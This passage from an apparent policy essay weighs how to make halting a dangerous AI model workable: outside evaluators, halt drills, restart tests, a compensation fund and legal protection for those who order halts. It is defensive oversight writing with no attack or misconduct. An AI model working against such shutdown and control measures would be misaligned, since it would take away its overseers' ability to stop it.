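The independent group that Second Thoughts proposes would not lose revenue or shares if the system were halted. But an outside evaluator may see only what the company provides, whereas a range safety officer receives tracking data directly. Perez therefore proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence.

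Whether the outsider can act alone also matters. Suppose a company would halt for 20 percent of real dangers and an outside evaluator for 50 percent, and their decisions are independent. They would stop 60 percent of the dangers if either could order a halt, but only 10 percent if both had to agree. Letting either act alone also produces more false alarms, so a halt ordered by the outsider could expire after a few days unless a court or regulator extended it.

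### Rehearsing a halt

A company that has never practised withdrawing a model may not know how long it takes or which services will fail. In 2025, OpenAI announced in its framework that it was giving safety drills lower priority and concentrating on continuous testing of its safeguards. Such testing can find weak safeguards, but it may not show whether the right people can coordinate to switch off a model at night.

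According to Perez, Microsoft's 2022 standard for responsible AI requires developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version of a system and how long the change would take to reach every user. A company could test that estimate by withdrawing a model from a small share of customers for an hour, after warning hospitals and others who depend on it.

Rehearsal would solve only part of the problem. In the earlier five-step illustration, increasing the chance that engineers carry out the order from 90 to 99 percent would raise the halt's overall chance of success only from 59 to 65 percent. Rehearsal might also make halts seem more routine, which could help people decide to order one.

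### Terms for restarting

A halt is easier to order if people know how it will end. If executives in the running example feared that the ten-day halt would last 60 days, they would expect to lose $6 billion, more than the company's $5 billion share of the harm. So they would keep the system running even if they were certain of the danger.

Halted stock trading resumes after 15 minutes whether or not investors have calmed down. Restarting on a timer would be reckless for AI, because a dangerous model does not become safer with time. AI developers have a better example in nuclear plants, where a restart depends on repairing the broken equipment. Developers could agree beforehand which tests a halted model must pass and who checks the results. They could then return the model to a few trusted users first, as happened with Mythos 5 in June 2026.

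The tests also need a deadline. For example, evaluators who had not finished within 14 days could be required to explain publicly what they still needed. Without a deadline, a company might reasonably fear that delays would make a temporary halt permanent.

### Paying for false alarms

Compensation could bring a company's threshold close to society's. If a fund paid 90 percent of the cost of the halt in the running example, the company would lose only $100 million, and its threshold would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent, the same as society's. If the fund paid only for false alarms, the threshold would be about 2.4 percent, but somebody would have to decide which alarms were false.

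Governments already compensate people for some losses caused by precautions. When bird flu reaches an American farm, the Department of Agriculture pays the farmer for birds destroyed to contain the disease, but not for birds that have already died of it, so farmers receive more if they report an outbreak early. An AI fund could similarly pay only companies that halted their systems within a fixed time of the trigger.

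A compensation fund would attract abuse. A company might halt an unprofitable model to collect the money, or take more risks because somebody else would pay for the interruption. The fund could reduce these problems by having an outsider confirm that the trigger was met, covering only part of the loss and charging higher contributions to companies with frequent alarms. Private insurers could offer similar cover, but their policies would need to pay for halts as well as disasters, or the company would still save money by keeping the model running.

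Taxpayers would have good reason to object to giving $900 million to one of the world's most valuable companies each time it stopped a dangerous product. A levy on frontier developers would be fairer, and would give each developer a financial interest in whether the others' safeguards worked.

### Protecting people who halt in good faith

Directors already have strong legal protection if they halt a model after studying the evidence. Employees and outside evaluators face more risk. An employee could lose a job and unvested shares, and a lawsuit could ruin an evaluator whose false alarm cost a developer $1 billion.

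A law could protect anyone who ordered a halt because they honestly and reasonably believed that a listed trigger had occurred. It would not cover someone who invented the evidence or had bet that the company's shares would fall. It also should not protect people who saw the trigger and did nothing, because carrying on would then be as safe for them as halting.

The protection would leave some customers worse off, since a business harmed by a mistaken halt could not sue the person who ordered it. The compensation fund could also pay part of these customers' losses, starting with hospitals and other customers with no alternative model.
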